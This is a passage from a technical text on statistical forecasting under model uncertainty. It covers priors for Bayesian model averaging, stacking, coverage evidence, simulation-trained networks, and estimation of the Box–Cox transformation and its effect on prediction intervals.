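In variable selection, the obvious neutral choice is to give all $2^p$ subsets the same prior probability. This is equivalent to including each variable independently with probability 1/2, so the analyst implicitly expects half of the candidates to matter. With 40 candidates, about 96% of the prior probability falls on models with 14 to 26 variables, and all the models with five or fewer together have less than one millionth.

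In the example with 50 observations and 40 noise predictors, BIC weights under this prior still give each noise predictor an average probability of about 20% if the noise variance is known, so the models in the average contain about eight noise predictors each. Averaging reduces the resulting error because it multiplies each coefficient by the predictor's probability. The noise predictors add about $0.16\sigma^2$ to the error variance, compared with $0.39\sigma^2$ when the analyst keeps the five best.

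A beta-binomial prior spreads the probability differently. In its simplest form, every number of variables from 0 to $p$ is equally likely, and all models of the same size share that probability equally. A model with $k$ variables then has the prior probability

$$p(S) = \frac{1}{p+1}\binom{p}{k}^{-1}.$$

This corrects for the number of candidates. Suppose one variable has a t statistic of 3 with 100 observations, which multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{4.5}/10 \approx 9$. The table compares the model containing only this variable with the model containing none.

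| Candidates | Chance that noise alone gives a t statistic beyond 3 | Odds for the variable, uniform prior | Odds, beta-binomial prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 3% | 9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 40 | 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

Under the uniform prior, the odds for adding a variable do not depend on how many variables the analyst searched. The beta-binomial prior divides those odds by the number of candidates, but this penalty weakens if the data clearly support many variables. With 40 candidates, the prior odds against adding a particular variable are 40 to 1 when the model is empty and less than 3 to 1 when it already has ten variables.

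Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, compared eight priors over models on 14 real data sets with 14 to 3,116 candidate variables. They split each data set at random 100 times, using three quarters for fitting and one quarter for testing forecasts. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the outcome, so lower scores are better. An interval from 180 to 220 scores 40 if it contains the outcome and 240 if the outcome is 225.

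The simple beta-binomial prior had the best overall score with each of the three parameter priors tested. The uniform prior did worse, and priors that penalised every extra variable very heavily did worst. The overall score also covers coefficient estimates, the identification of variables and point forecasts, but the rankings were consistent across these tasks. The study compared only averaging methods, so it does not measure how much averaging improves on selecting a single model.

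### Priors over a model's parameters

An analyst who knows little about a coefficient may give it a very wide prior. Within one model this is harmless, but it can remove the model from the average. Suppose the estimated price effect in the firm's regression is 0.3 with a standard error $s = 0.1$, so the t statistic is 3. If the effect has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise variance is known, the data multiply the odds for including price by

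$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\right).$$

The table assumes that the models with and without price have equal prior probabilities.

| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | Estimated effect if price is included | Weight on the model with price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.300 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.300 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 1% |

Once $\tau$ is large, increasing it further barely changes the estimate, but the larger model's weight falls almost in proportion to $1/\tau$. A wide prior spreads its probability over enormous effects that the data rule out, which lowers the model's marginal likelihood. As $\tau$ grows without bound, the smaller model gets all the weight, whatever the data. This is Bartlett's paradox, which Maurice Bartlett described in 1957.

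Lindley's paradox has the same cause. It arises when the prior stays fixed while the standard error shrinks as the data accumulate. This is why the BIC weight for a t statistic of 2 fell from 42% to 7% as the sample grew, although that t statistic is equally significant at both sample sizes.

The usual remedy ties the width of the prior to the precision of the data. Zellner's g-prior sets the prior variance of the coefficients to $g$ times the sampling variance of their least-squares estimates, so the prior carries as much information as $n/g$ observations. Porwal and Raftery favour $g = \sqrt n$, which roughly halves BIC's penalty for each variable. With 100 observations and a t statistic of 3, the model that includes price then gets a weight of about 95%, compared with 90% under BIC.

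### The objections of 1995

#### Where the probabilities come from

The discussion printed with Draper's paper includes several objections to the whole approach. One came from David Cox, who had chaired a group that forecast AIDS cases in England and Wales in 1988. The group's report showed the results of 11 models and discussed their strengths and weaknesses in two pages. Cox asked where prior probabilities for those models would have come from, and whether adding them would have given the report "an air of bogus quantification".

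Draper's best reply is that somebody has to decide how many hospital beds to provide. If the statistician stops at a chart of 11 curves, the decision-maker has to weigh them by intuition, which may be worse. He also noted that the likelihood functions Cox used for observational data rest on judgement. He recommended varying the prior probabilities over a plausible range to see whether the conclusion changes.

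That check is informative when the forecast extrapolates. In the Challenger analysis, doubling the prior probability of the model that includes the square of temperature raises the variance of the erosion probability from 0.047 to about 0.063, while its mean falls only from 0.88 to 0.86. This doesn't affect the case against launching, but the stated uncertainty depends noticeably on a prior probability that nobody could measure.

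#### Many narrow models

John Tukey imagined a set of models that all fit the data and agree on the point forecast. One has wide limits around that forecast, and either three or twelve others have narrow limits. Averaging the models gives much narrower limits when there are twelve narrow models than when there are three. Tukey thought this quite wrong, because the wide model might still be nearest to reality.

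Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 under the wide model and 5 under each narrow one, and all the models have equal weight.

| Models in the average | 95% interval | Coverage if the wide model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wide model only | ±39 | 95% |
| Wide model and 3 narrow ones | ±26 | 80% |
| Wide model and 12 narrow ones | ±13 | 48% |

Tukey preferred to choose a collection of models before seeing the data, drop those the data make unreasonable, and take the most conservative result among the rest. His approach resembles the combined range of acceptable models that Copas and Eguchi studied, except that he would fix the candidates in advance.

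Draper accepted that near-copies distort the average, and advised dropping them or splitting one model's prior probability among them. This answers Tukey if the twelve narrow models are variations on one idea. If they are distinct, the analyst still has to judge how much probability the wide model deserves. Draper argued that always taking the worst limits is too costly when a government has to divide one budget among many problems.

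#### Overfitting and proper priors

Lindley argued that averaging is not needed to prevent overfitting. The full regression contains every smaller one as a special case, with some coefficients equal to zero, and extra information is expected to be valuable. He blamed overfitting on least squares, which is equivalent to an improper prior that spreads probability evenly over an infinite range. In his view, overfitting is not a problem with proper priors, whose total probability is one.

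The noise example shows that a proper prior is not enough. If the analyst includes all 40 predictors and gives the coefficients a proper prior carrying as much information as one observation, the estimates shrink by only 2% and still add about $0.77\sigma^2$ to the error variance, twice as much as the five best predictors do. Lindley's argument holds on average over data sets generated from the analyst's own prior, and this prior implies sizeable effects that the data do not contain. Lindley did say that the priors should come from realistic considerations, which is a much stronger requirement than being proper.

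Draper was not sure he fully understood Lindley's point, but he agreed that analysts should usually treat doubt about a coefficient as a matter of degree instead of either keeping or dropping the variable. He recommended a hierarchical regression, in which the data help determine how far to shrink all the coefficients. With 40 noise predictors, this would shrink the coefficients nearly to zero.

#### Events on nobody's list

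Draper conceded that model averaging cannot protect a forecaster from something totally unexpected, and wrote that this problem has no solution. He asked how much probability an analyst should have given to an event like the 1973 oil embargo several years beforehand. Reserving some probability for "other" does not help much, because the analyst still has to forecast prices for that case.

As a partial safeguard, Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng suggested that analysts check the combined model against the observed data, as they would a single model. This check can reveal a feature of the past that all the candidates miss, such as sudden jumps in price, but not a kind of event that has never occurred.

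### When every candidate is wrong

Posterior weights are calculated by assuming that one of the candidates generated the data. If none did, nearly all the weight eventually goes to one wrong model as the data accumulate. Spiegelhalter made this point in the discussion of Draper's paper, citing a 1966 result by Berk.

The reason is that a model's log marginal likelihood is roughly a sum over observations. If one candidate fits slightly better on average, its lead grows in proportion to $n$ and its odds grow exponentially. Let $d_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from model $i$, which is the average log score per observation that a forecaster loses by using the model instead of the true process. Then, for large $n$,

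$$\log\frac{p(S_i\mid x)}{p(S_j\mid x)} \approx n\,(d_j - d_i).$$

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with no parameters to estimate. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The closest candidate has mean 3 and $d = 0.08$, and the next has mean 4 and $d = 0.18$. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, the odds in favour of mean 3 over mean 4 are $e^{0.1n}$. The model with mean 3 then gets 73% of the weight with 10 observations and more than 99% with 50.

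The harm to a forecast can be larger than in this example, where the final 95% interval still covers 93% of outcomes. The trend line and the autoregression for the firm's sales had weights of 57% and 43%. Suppose sales follow neither model, but the trend line keeps its small average advantage per month. With ten times as much data, its weight would be 95%. If the models still forecast 200 and 180, the between-model variance would fall from 98 to 18, even though neither model had become more accurate.

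Spiegelhalter advised using a few distinct models for small samples and a much finer set for large ones. Draper agreed, and added that a continuous family of models is often preferable when the analyst can construct one. In the example from Yao and colleagues, a single model with an unknown mean would include all eight candidates and the truth. Yao and colleagues would ideally use such a family too, but note that building and fitting it can take a lot of work.

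### Stacking

Stacking is a way to choose the weights without assuming that any candidate is true. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when David Wolpert and Breiman used it to combine point forecasts. Yao and colleagues extend it to whole forecast distributions. The analyst leaves out each observation $x_i$ in turn and computes the density $p(x_i \mid x_{-i}, S_k)$ that model $k$, fitted to the other observations, gives to it. The weights are the solution to

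$$\max_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k} w_k\,p(x_i\mid x_{-i},S_k), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The forecast is a mixture of the models' forecast distributions with these weights, and the quantiles of the mixture give the interval. Dustin and Clarke obtain intervals this way from a stacked average of five penalised regressions.

A model's posterior probability depends on how well that model alone accounts for the entire data set, whereas stacking chooses weights by how well the mixture predicts each left-out value. Two models can therefore both keep a substantial weight if each predicts some of the observations better than the other. In the example with means 3 and 4, the stacking weights settle at about 62% and 38% as the sample grows. The log score lost per observation is then about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the single model with the highest posterior weight. The stacked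 95% interval is slightly too wide, with about 97% coverage, because no mixture of these candidates matches the true distribution exactly.

Stacking also deals with Tukey's problem of duplicate models. Yao and colleagues fixed the sample size at 15 and added copies of the candidate with mean 4. If the sample mean is 3.4, posterior weighting gives this candidate 18% of the weight when it appears once and a total of 53% when it appears five times. As they added copies, the forecasts from posterior weighting got worse, while the stacked forecasts stayed the same apart from small numerical differences.

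Yao and colleagues then simulated regressions with 15 weak predictors. When each candidate contained only one predictor, all of them were wrong, and stacking had the best log score at nearly every sample size from 5 to 200. Posterior averaging always beat selecting a single model, but its advantage vanished as its weight concentrated on one candidate. When the candidates included the true model, stacking found it in large samples, but posterior averaging did not, because of the priors on the coefficients.

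Stacking is less reliable with little data. The leave-one-out scores are noisy, and Yao and colleagues found that their approximation of these scores was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. For a sales series, predicting a left-out month from the months on both sides is also easier than forecasting. For time series, Yao and colleagues cite Geweke and Amisano, who instead choose the weights by the log score of past forecasts.

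Stacking also can only combine the candidate models. If every model forecasts too high a price, as all the oil models did for 1986, any weighted average of their forecasts is too high as well.

### Coverage on held-out data

The best-known coverage test of posterior averaging uses body-fat data on 251 men. Hoeting and colleagues used one part of the data to average over regressions on 13 measurements and to select single models by standard methods, then tested the 90% prediction intervals on the rest. Model uncertainty was considerable. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most probable regression on the full data had 14% of the posterior probability, and the ten most probable together had 57%. Stepwise selection, $C_p$ and adjusted $R^2$ all chose the same regression with eight predictors.

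In a comment on the paper, Draper added the regression with all 13 measurements to the comparison. That regression's 90% intervals contained 95.0% of the 142 men used for fitting and 86.4% (standard error 3.3 points) of the other 109. This coverage was better than that of any selected model, but not better than that of averaging. With about 100 men in the test, one split cannot distinguish methods whose coverage differs by a few points.

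Draper then simulated a data set ten times as large with the same means and correlations. The intervals from the full regression contained 89.2% of new observations, so the shortfall almost disappeared. Draper asked why analysts select variables at all in such cases. Averaging seems most valuable for correcting the shortfall when there are few observations per candidate variable. The fitting data here had about 11 per variable.

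Hoeting and colleagues also compared predictive log scores, instead of coverage, using data on 304 patients with a liver disease. They fitted the models to half of the patients and predicted deaths in the other half. Lower scores are better, and averaging scored 217.1, compared with 220.7 for stepwise selection and 221.6 for the single most probable model, an improvement of about 6% per death. They also sorted the patients into risk groups. In the group that averaging rated high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for stepwise selection. Draper calculated standard errors of 5 and 6 points and concluded that the practical advantage was small.

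The wider evidence is similar, although much of it comes from people who developed the method. In the discussion of Draper's 1995 paper, David Madigan reported that, in most of the data sets he and his colleagues had analysed, averaging predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen. Porwal and Raftery's study supports a beta-binomial prior, but its interval scores combine interval width with a penalty for misses, so they do not measure actual coverage.

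### Networks trained on simulated data

A neural network can learn to approximate the averaged forecast without calculating any model's weight. The training works as follows.

1. Draw a model structure from the prior over structures, then draw its parameters from their prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that model and hide one of the outcomes.
3. Have the network predict the hidden outcome from the rest of the data set, and score its forecast distribution by the log score.
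4. Adjust the network and repeat with a new data set, millions of times.

The forecast that maximises the expected score is the average over all structures and parameters, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the visible data. A perfectly trained network would therefore produce this average. After training, the network can forecast from a new data set in one step, without search or fitting.

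TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this method to tables of data, where the task is to predict one column from the others. The simulator generates tables from randomly drawn causal relationships, and simple relationships are more likely to be drawn.

This approach replaces the list of candidates with a simulator, which can cover far more structures than an analyst could list. But the simulator is still a prior, and its settings matter in the same way. Suppose it gives price no effect in half of the data sets, and in the other half draws the effect from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A well-trained network that then sees the firm's estimate of 0.3 and standard error of 0.1 will predict as if there were a 90% probability that price matters. If the standard deviation is 100 instead of 1, that probability falls to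 8%.

The intervals of a well-trained network have the right coverage on average over data sets from its own simulator. Real data can differ from anything the simulator produces, so coverage on real data has to be measured separately. The closest evidence comes from tests of pretrained models by Adler and colleagues (2025) and Ebrahim and colleagues (2026), although these models learn at least partly from real series. Their coverage was close to nominal on the M4 monthly series, but some of their intervals were too narrow on simulated series with a drift or at long horizons.

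## Estimating a Box–Cox transformation from the data

An analyst choosing between modelling sales and modelling log sales can instead use the Box–Cox family of power transformations, which includes both and everything in between, and let software estimate which member fits the data best. This fits Draper's advice to replace a list of models with a continuous family where possible. Forecasters often use such a transformation because monthly fluctuations tend to grow as sales grow. But the transformation is then estimated from the same data as the forecast, and a naive interval leaves out the error in estimating it. Bagged exponential smoothing also leaves out this error, because all its copies of the series share one estimated transformation.

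### The power family and its likelihood

For positive values $y$, the Box–Cox transformation with parameter $\lambda$ is

$$y^{(\lambda)} = \begin{cases} (y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda & \lambda \neq 0,\\ \log y & \lambda = 0.\end{cases}$$

Apart from shifts and rescaling, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the data as they are, $\lambda = 1/2$ takes square roots and $\lambda = -1$ takes reciprocals. Subtracting 1 from $y^\lambda$ and dividing by $\lambda$ makes the transformation approach $\log y$ as $\lambda$ approaches 0. For $y = 100$, the formula gives 4.71 at $\lambda = 0.01$, close to $\log 100 = 4.61$.

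The analyst cannot choose $\lambda$ by comparing residual sums of squares directly, because each value of $\lambda$ puts the data in different units. Suppose five stores sell 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 units, and the model is a common mean plus noise. The residual sum of squares is 14,880 for the sales and 4.8 for their logarithms, mostly because logarithms are smaller numbers.

The likelihood corrects for this. The density of $y$ is the normal density of $y^{(\lambda)}$ multiplied by the slope of the transformation, $y^{\lambda-1}$. For each $\lambda$, the analyst fits the model by least squares and puts the best-fitting coefficients and noise variance into the likelihood. Apart from a constant, the resulting profile log-likelihood is

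$$L(\lambda) = -\frac n2\log\frac{\mathrm{RSS}(\lambda)}{n} + (\lambda-1)\sum_i\log y_i .$$

It is easier to calculate from a rescaled version of the data. If $\dot y$ is the geometric mean of the observations, then

$$z^{(\lambda)} = \frac{y^{(\lambda)}}{\dot y^{\lambda-1}}, \qquad L(\lambda) = -\frac n2\log\frac{S(\lambda)}{n},$$

where $S(\lambda)$ is the residual sum of squares after fitting the model to $z^{(\lambda)}$. The rescaled data are in units of sales whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the best $\lambda$ is the one with the smallest $S(\lambda)$. The geometric mean of the five stores is 40.

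| $\lambda$ | Residual sum of squares, $y^{(\lambda)}$ | Residual sum of squares, $z^{(\lambda)}$ | Log-likelihood below its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,880 | 14,880 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 229 | 9,153 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 7,687 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 9,153 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.006 | 14,880 | 1.65 |

The logarithm fits best, as expected for sales that double from one store to the next. An approximate 95% confidence interval for $\lambda$ contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. With only five stores, this interval extends below −1 and above 1, so it includes all the usual transformations. Comparing the AIC of a model for sales with that of a model for log sales requires the same correction, because without it the logarithm will nearly always appear to fit better.

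Even a fairly long record may leave $\lambda$ uncertain. Hawkins (2023), in *Quantile-Quantile Methodology*, simulated 10,000 samples of 120 values whose logarithms were normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimates of $\lambda$ had a standard deviation of 0.31 around the true value of zero, so many samples would have led to a square root or its reciprocal. In samples with about twice the relative spread, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.14. For a large sample that is normal on the log scale with standard deviation $\sigma$, likelihood theory gives $\hat\lambda$ a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/(3n)}/\sigma$, which is 0.30 in the first case. If sales vary by only a few per cent, the data contain almost no information about $\lambda$, but every transformation is then nearly a straight line over their range.

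### What Box and Cox did in 1964

Box and Cox (1964) proposed the method for analysing experiments in *An Analysis of Transformations*. They assumed that for some unknown $\lambda$ the transformed observations follow a linear regression with normal errors of constant variance. They drew inferences about $\lambda$ from the profile likelihood and from Bayes' theorem. With a uniform prior for $\lambda$, the posterior density is proportional to $S(\lambda)^{-\nu/2}$, where $\nu$ is the number of residual degrees of freedom.

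In the Bayesian version, a flat prior for the regression coefficients that ignored $\lambda$ would have given nonsensical results, because the units and size of the coefficients depend on $\lambda$. Box and Cox solved this by scaling the prior with the geometric mean of the observations. In the printed discussion, John Nelder asked whether a prior that contains the data might be illegal, and another speaker called it a "pseudo-prior". Box and Cox replied that some such allowance was essential.

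Box and Cox recommended choosing a convenient value near the estimate of $\lambda$, partly for ease of interpretation, and carrying out an ordinary analysis on that scale, rather than using the estimate itself. One of their examples used the survival times of 48 animals, each given one of three poisons and one of four treatments. The estimate was −0.75, with a 95% interval from −1.13 to −0.37, and they chose −1 because the reciprocal of a survival time can be read as a rate of dying. With the data rescaled to make the variances comparable, the transformation cut the variance within groups to about a third of its original value. It also removed most of the apparent interaction between poison and treatment. They described the gain as equivalent to a threefold increase in experimental effort.

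The other example was the number of loading cycles that 27 samples of worsted yarn survived before breaking. The estimated power was −0.06, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.06, and Box and Cox chose the logarithm. The experimenters had fitted a ten-coefficient equation with squares and products of the three factors, and had reached complicated conclusions. After taking logarithms, a linear equation with four coefficients was enough.

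The estimate of $\lambda$ depends on which variables are in the model. When Box and Cox put the squares and products back into the yarn equation, the interval for $\lambda$ widened to run from −0.48 to 0.13. Most of the apparent precision had come from assuming that the linear equation was right on some scale. An analyst who selects variables and estimates $\lambda$ from the same data is making a joint choice, and a bootstrap that repeats only the variable selection leaves out the estimation of $\lambda$.

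#### Their allowance for the choice

In Section 7, Box and Cox considered whether the later analysis should allow for having estimated $\lambda$. They concluded, using an approximation to the posterior distribution, that it is enough to subtract one residual degree of freedom for each parameter in the transformation. For the yarn data this leaves 22 residual degrees of freedom instead of 23, which makes the intervals for the effects about 2.5% wider. The result holds for effects on the rescaled data $z^{(\lambda)}$.

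They also warned against testing for an interaction on the estimated scale, because the estimated $\lambda$ may be the value that happens to make the interaction look small. They proposed instead maximising the log-likelihood over $\lambda$ with and without the interaction terms, and comparing twice the difference with a chi-square distribution.

### The dispute over coefficients

Peter Bickel and Kjell Doksum reached a very different conclusion in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited* (1981). They found that, without the rescaling, estimating $\lambda$ can make the variances of the coefficients of $y^{(\lambda)}$ many times larger.

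In *On prediction and the power transformation family* (1981), Raymond Carroll and David Ruppert considered 20 observations whose true transformation is the logarithm. The mean of $\log y$ is $5 + c$, where $c$ is a predictor with mean zero and variance one, and the noise has standard deviation 1. If the analyst knows that $\lambda = 0$, the estimated intercept and slope each have a variance of $1/20$. If the analyst has to estimate $\lambda$, the variance of the slope is 7.8 times as large and that of the intercept 50 times as large, according to likelihood theory. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the slope, which treats $\lambda$ as known, would then contain the true value only about half of the time.

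The inflation comes from the change of units. Near $\log y = 5$, the slope of $y^{(\lambda)}$ is about $e^{5\lambda}$ times the slope of $\log y$. The standard deviation of $\hat\lambda$ is 0.12 here, so an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0 is an ordinary error.

| $\lambda$ used | Slope for $y^{(\lambda)}$ | Slope for $z^{(\lambda)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 150 |

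The relationship between $y$ and the predictor is practically the same in all three rows. The rescaled slope, which is the effect in the original units of $y$ at a typical observation, hardly changes.

Box and Cox (1981) replied in *An Analysis of Transformations Revisited, Rebutted* with a more extreme example, in which two groups have values near 995 and 1,005, each with a standard deviation close to 1. The difference between the groups is 10 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.00001 with $\lambda = -1$. The data could not show which scale is better, because a reciprocal is almost a straight line between 995 and 1,005. An estimate of the difference on an unknown scale could therefore be virtually anything, although the groups clearly differ by about 10. After rescaling by the geometric mean, the difference is about 10 for both values of $\lambda$. Box and Cox called Bickel and Doksum's conclusion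 obvious and "scientifically irrelevant", since a number has no meaning without a known scale.

Hinkley and Runger took the same side in *The analysis of transformed data* (1984), arguing that the relevant distribution of the coefficients is the one conditional on the estimated $\lambda$, because the analyst reports the coefficients together with the scale. In Carroll and Ruppert's example, the slope and $\hat\lambda$ have a correlation of 0.93, and conditioning on $\hat\lambda$ reduces the slope's variance from 7.8 back to about 1 in the same units. On this view, the analyst can proceed as if $\lambda$ had been known.

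Neither side made a mathematical error. Bickel and Doksum's result matters if somebody treats a slope of 1.7 as an estimate of the slope on the log scale, for example by comparing it with a slope from another study that estimated a different $\lambda$. Rescaling the data does not make the two slopes comparable, because each study has its own geometric mean. Atkinson, Riani and Corbellini (2021), in *The Box-Cox Transformation*, advise using $y^{(\lambda)}$ at the chosen round value when comparing data sets. Within one data set, Box and Cox have the better argument, because when the data cannot determine $\lambda$, its value barely affects which group is higher or by how many standard errors.

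The conditional argument still runs into difficulties with hypothesis tests in unbalanced designs, according to Carroll and Ruppert's summary in *Power Transformations When Fitting Theoretical Models to Data*. The choice of round value also matters in large samples. Atkinson and colleagues describe 509 observations on the use of loyalty cards. Once outliers are removed, tests reject $\lambda = 1/3$ but accept 0.4, so a grid of familiar powers would be too coarse.

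Carroll and Ruppert avoid the problem by transforming both sides of the equation. If theory gives a formula $f(x,\theta)$ for the response, they fit

$$y^{(\lambda)} = f(x,\theta)^{(\lambda)} + \varepsilon .$$

The formula then gives the median of $y$ for any $\lambda$, so the meaning of $\theta$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, and estimating $\lambda$ makes the estimates of $\theta$ only slightly more variable. This approach requires a formula that the analyst trusts on the original scale, which few forecasters have.

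### Returning to the original units

A firm that forecasts next month's sales wants a number of units sold, whatever scale the model uses. The objection about scale therefore doesn't apply, and the remaining question is whether estimating $\lambda$ makes the forecasts worse. The firm first has to convert the forecast back to units sold, which works differently for interval limits and for averages.

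The transformation preserves the order of values. Log sales lie between $a$ and $b$ exactly when sales lie between $e^a$ and $e^b$, so an interval with 95% coverage on the log scale still has 95% coverage for sales after back-transformation. The median of log sales also back-transforms to the median of sales, because half of the outcomes remain on each side of it.

Back-transforming the mean of the transformed data does not generally give the mean on the original scale. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 100 or 400. The average of their logarithms is $\log 200$, which back-transforms to 200, but average sales are 250. If log sales are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then median sales are $e^\mu$ and mean sales are $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. If instead the square root of sales has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, mean sales exceed the back-transformed forecast $\mu^2$ by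 $\sigma^2$.

Whether a forecaster should report the median or the mean depends on how the forecast will be used. The median minimizes average absolute error, and the mean minimizes average squared error. Box and Cox pointed out in 1964 that for quantities that add up, such as the yields of successive batches, the long-run total depends on the mean. If each of 50 stores has median sales of 200 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the medians add up to 10,000, but expected total sales are about 11,300.

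The correction for the back-transformed mean is wrong for the interval limits. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for power-transformed time series*, describe several published ways of building an interval. One multiplies the back-transformed limits by the correction for the mean, and another takes the corrected mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations in original units. The table shows the results for one store with median sales of 200 and $\sigma = 0.5$, assuming log sales are exactly normal and the forecaster knows both parameters.

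| Nominal 95% interval | Limits | Chance that sales fall below | Chance that sales fall above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-transformed limits | 75 to 533 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same limits × 1.133 | 85 to 604 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | −10 to 463 | 0% | 4.6% |

All three intervals contain between 94% and 95.4% of outcomes, so a check of overall coverage would hardly distinguish them. But with the symmetric interval, a firm that stocks up to the upper limit would run out almost twice as often as planned.

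When $\lambda$ is not zero, back-transforming a normal forecast interval can give a wrong limit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the transformed value cannot be below −2 because sales cannot be negative, but a normal distribution has no such bound. If the forecast for the square root of sales is 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the lower limit of the 95% interval is −0.94. Squaring it gives 0.88, but the correct lower limit is zero.

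### The cost of estimating λ for a forecast

Carroll and Ruppert measured the cost as the increase in the mean squared error of the estimated median of $y$. In a regression on one predictor where the true transformation is the logarithm, the average increase over new observations like the old ones is at most 50%. Let $\beta$ be the slope in units of the noise standard deviation, and let $A = \mu_4 - 1 - \mu_3^2$, where $\mu_3$ and $\mu_4$ are the third and fourth moments of the standardised predictor. The average cost then works out as

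$$\frac{1 + A\beta^4}{2\,(6 + 8\beta^2 + A\beta^4)} .$$

When the predictor only separates two equal groups, $A$ is zero and estimating $\lambda$ increases the error by at most 8%. In the example with 20 observations, $A$ is 0.79 and the increase is 6%, although the variance of the slope is 7.8 times as large. The errors in $\hat\lambda$ and in the coefficients almost cancel, as they do in a regression with two strongly correlated predictors, where the separate coefficients are unstable but the combined prediction is stable. For models with $p$ coefficients and small noise, the average increase is about $1/p$, roughly what one extra coefficient would add.

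The increase in error varies around the average. Carroll and Ruppert simulated the example 600 times and found that the error at the centre of the data was 35% larger when they estimated $\lambda$, compared with 27% in theory. At the edge, with $c = -1.65$, the error was 8% larger, compared with 1% in theory.

These figures are for the estimated median, but most of the uncertainty about a single future value comes from noise. At the centre, the estimated median has an error variance of $\sigma^2/20$, so increasing that variance by 35% raises the standard deviation of the forecast error by less than 1%.

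An error in $\hat\lambda$ also changes the shape of the forecast distribution. Suppose log sales are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25 around $\log 200$, and 120 observations give an estimate of 0.3 instead of the true value of 0, a typical error in Hawkins's simulation. If the estimated mean and variance are otherwise accurate, the 95% interval runs from 119 to 319 instead of 123 to 326. Sales exceed the upper limit 3.1% of the time and fall below the lower one 1.9% of the time, so total coverage is still 95%. Sales exceed the upper 99% limit, which a firm might use to set its stock, 1.4% of the time instead of 1%.

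#### Forecasts beyond the data

These reassuring results, like Leeb's conditions for prediction intervals, do not cover forecasts from a trend. For example, a firm's sales might grow from 100 to 200 over ten years without the data showing on which scale the growth was linear.

| Straight line on the scale of | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales ($\lambda = 1$) | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
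| Square root ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 146 | 200 | 263 | 334 |
| Logarithm ($\lambda = 0$) | 141 | 200 | 283 | 400 |

Halfway through the record the lines differ by at most 9 units, but ten years after its end they differ by 100. In Carroll and Ruppert's example, the same likelihood theory implies that estimating $\lambda$ raises the mean squared error of the median by about 45% at a point twice as far from the centre as the edge of the data, and more than doubles it at three times that distance.

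Atkinson and colleagues show a related problem with measurements of the jaw length of 167 foetuses. Length increases linearly with age, and so does its scatter. Estimating $\lambda$ for the response alone gives 0.75, a compromise between keeping the line straight and making the scatter constant. Taking logarithms of length makes the scatter constant but bends the line, so the model needs a squared term, and its forecasts curve away from the straight line after 28 weeks. Transforming both sides of the model equation gives an estimate of −0.08 and keeps length linear in age. One parameter cannot always correct both the trend and the noise, and maximizing the likelihood does not take into account which matters more for the forecast.

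### Bootstrap intervals that re-estimate λ

Pascual and colleagues built a residual bootstrap for ARIMA models of transformed series. It re-estimates the ARIMA parameters on each bootstrap copy of the series and converts each simulated future value to original units. The quantiles of the converted values are the limits of the prediction intervals, which need no correction for the mean and do not require normal noise. In simulations, the intervals did as well as the best alternatives when the noise was normal and tended to do better when it was heavy-tailed or skewed.

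This procedure treats both $\lambda$ and the ARIMA structure as known. Pascual and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many analysts decide to take logarithms beforehand. If the analyst estimated $\lambda$ from the data, the bootstrap has to estimate it again on every bootstrap series, which takes some care with units.

1. Estimate $\lambda$ and the model on the original series.
2. Simulate a copy on the transformed scale and undo the transformation with the original estimate $\hat\lambda$, so that the copy is in units of sales.
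3. Estimate $\lambda$ on the copy, transform the copy with this new value $\lambda^*$, and refit the model.
4. Transform the observed series with $\lambda^*$ and forecast from its last values with the refitted model. Add noise drawn from the refitted model's residuals, because the original residuals are in the units of $\hat\lambda$.
5. Undo the transformation with $\lambda^*$, and repeat steps 2 to 5.

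Copies with different values of $\lambda^*$ extend a trend differently, so the interval widens with the horizon in a way it would not if $\lambda$ were fixed. If the analyst also selected the model structure, the program should repeat that selection in step 3.

A published bootstrap that does re-estimate the transformation comes from small-area statistics, which estimates a typical value for each of many districts from a few observations in each. In *Estimation and Prediction in Transformed Nested Error Regression Models*, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2014) replace the Box–Cox family with the dual power transformation, $(y^\lambda - y^{-\lambda})/2\lambda$, which can take any real value, so the transformed data can be exactly normal. Box–Cox values have a lower bound and so cannot be exactly normal, and they note that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\lambda$ is then not consistent.

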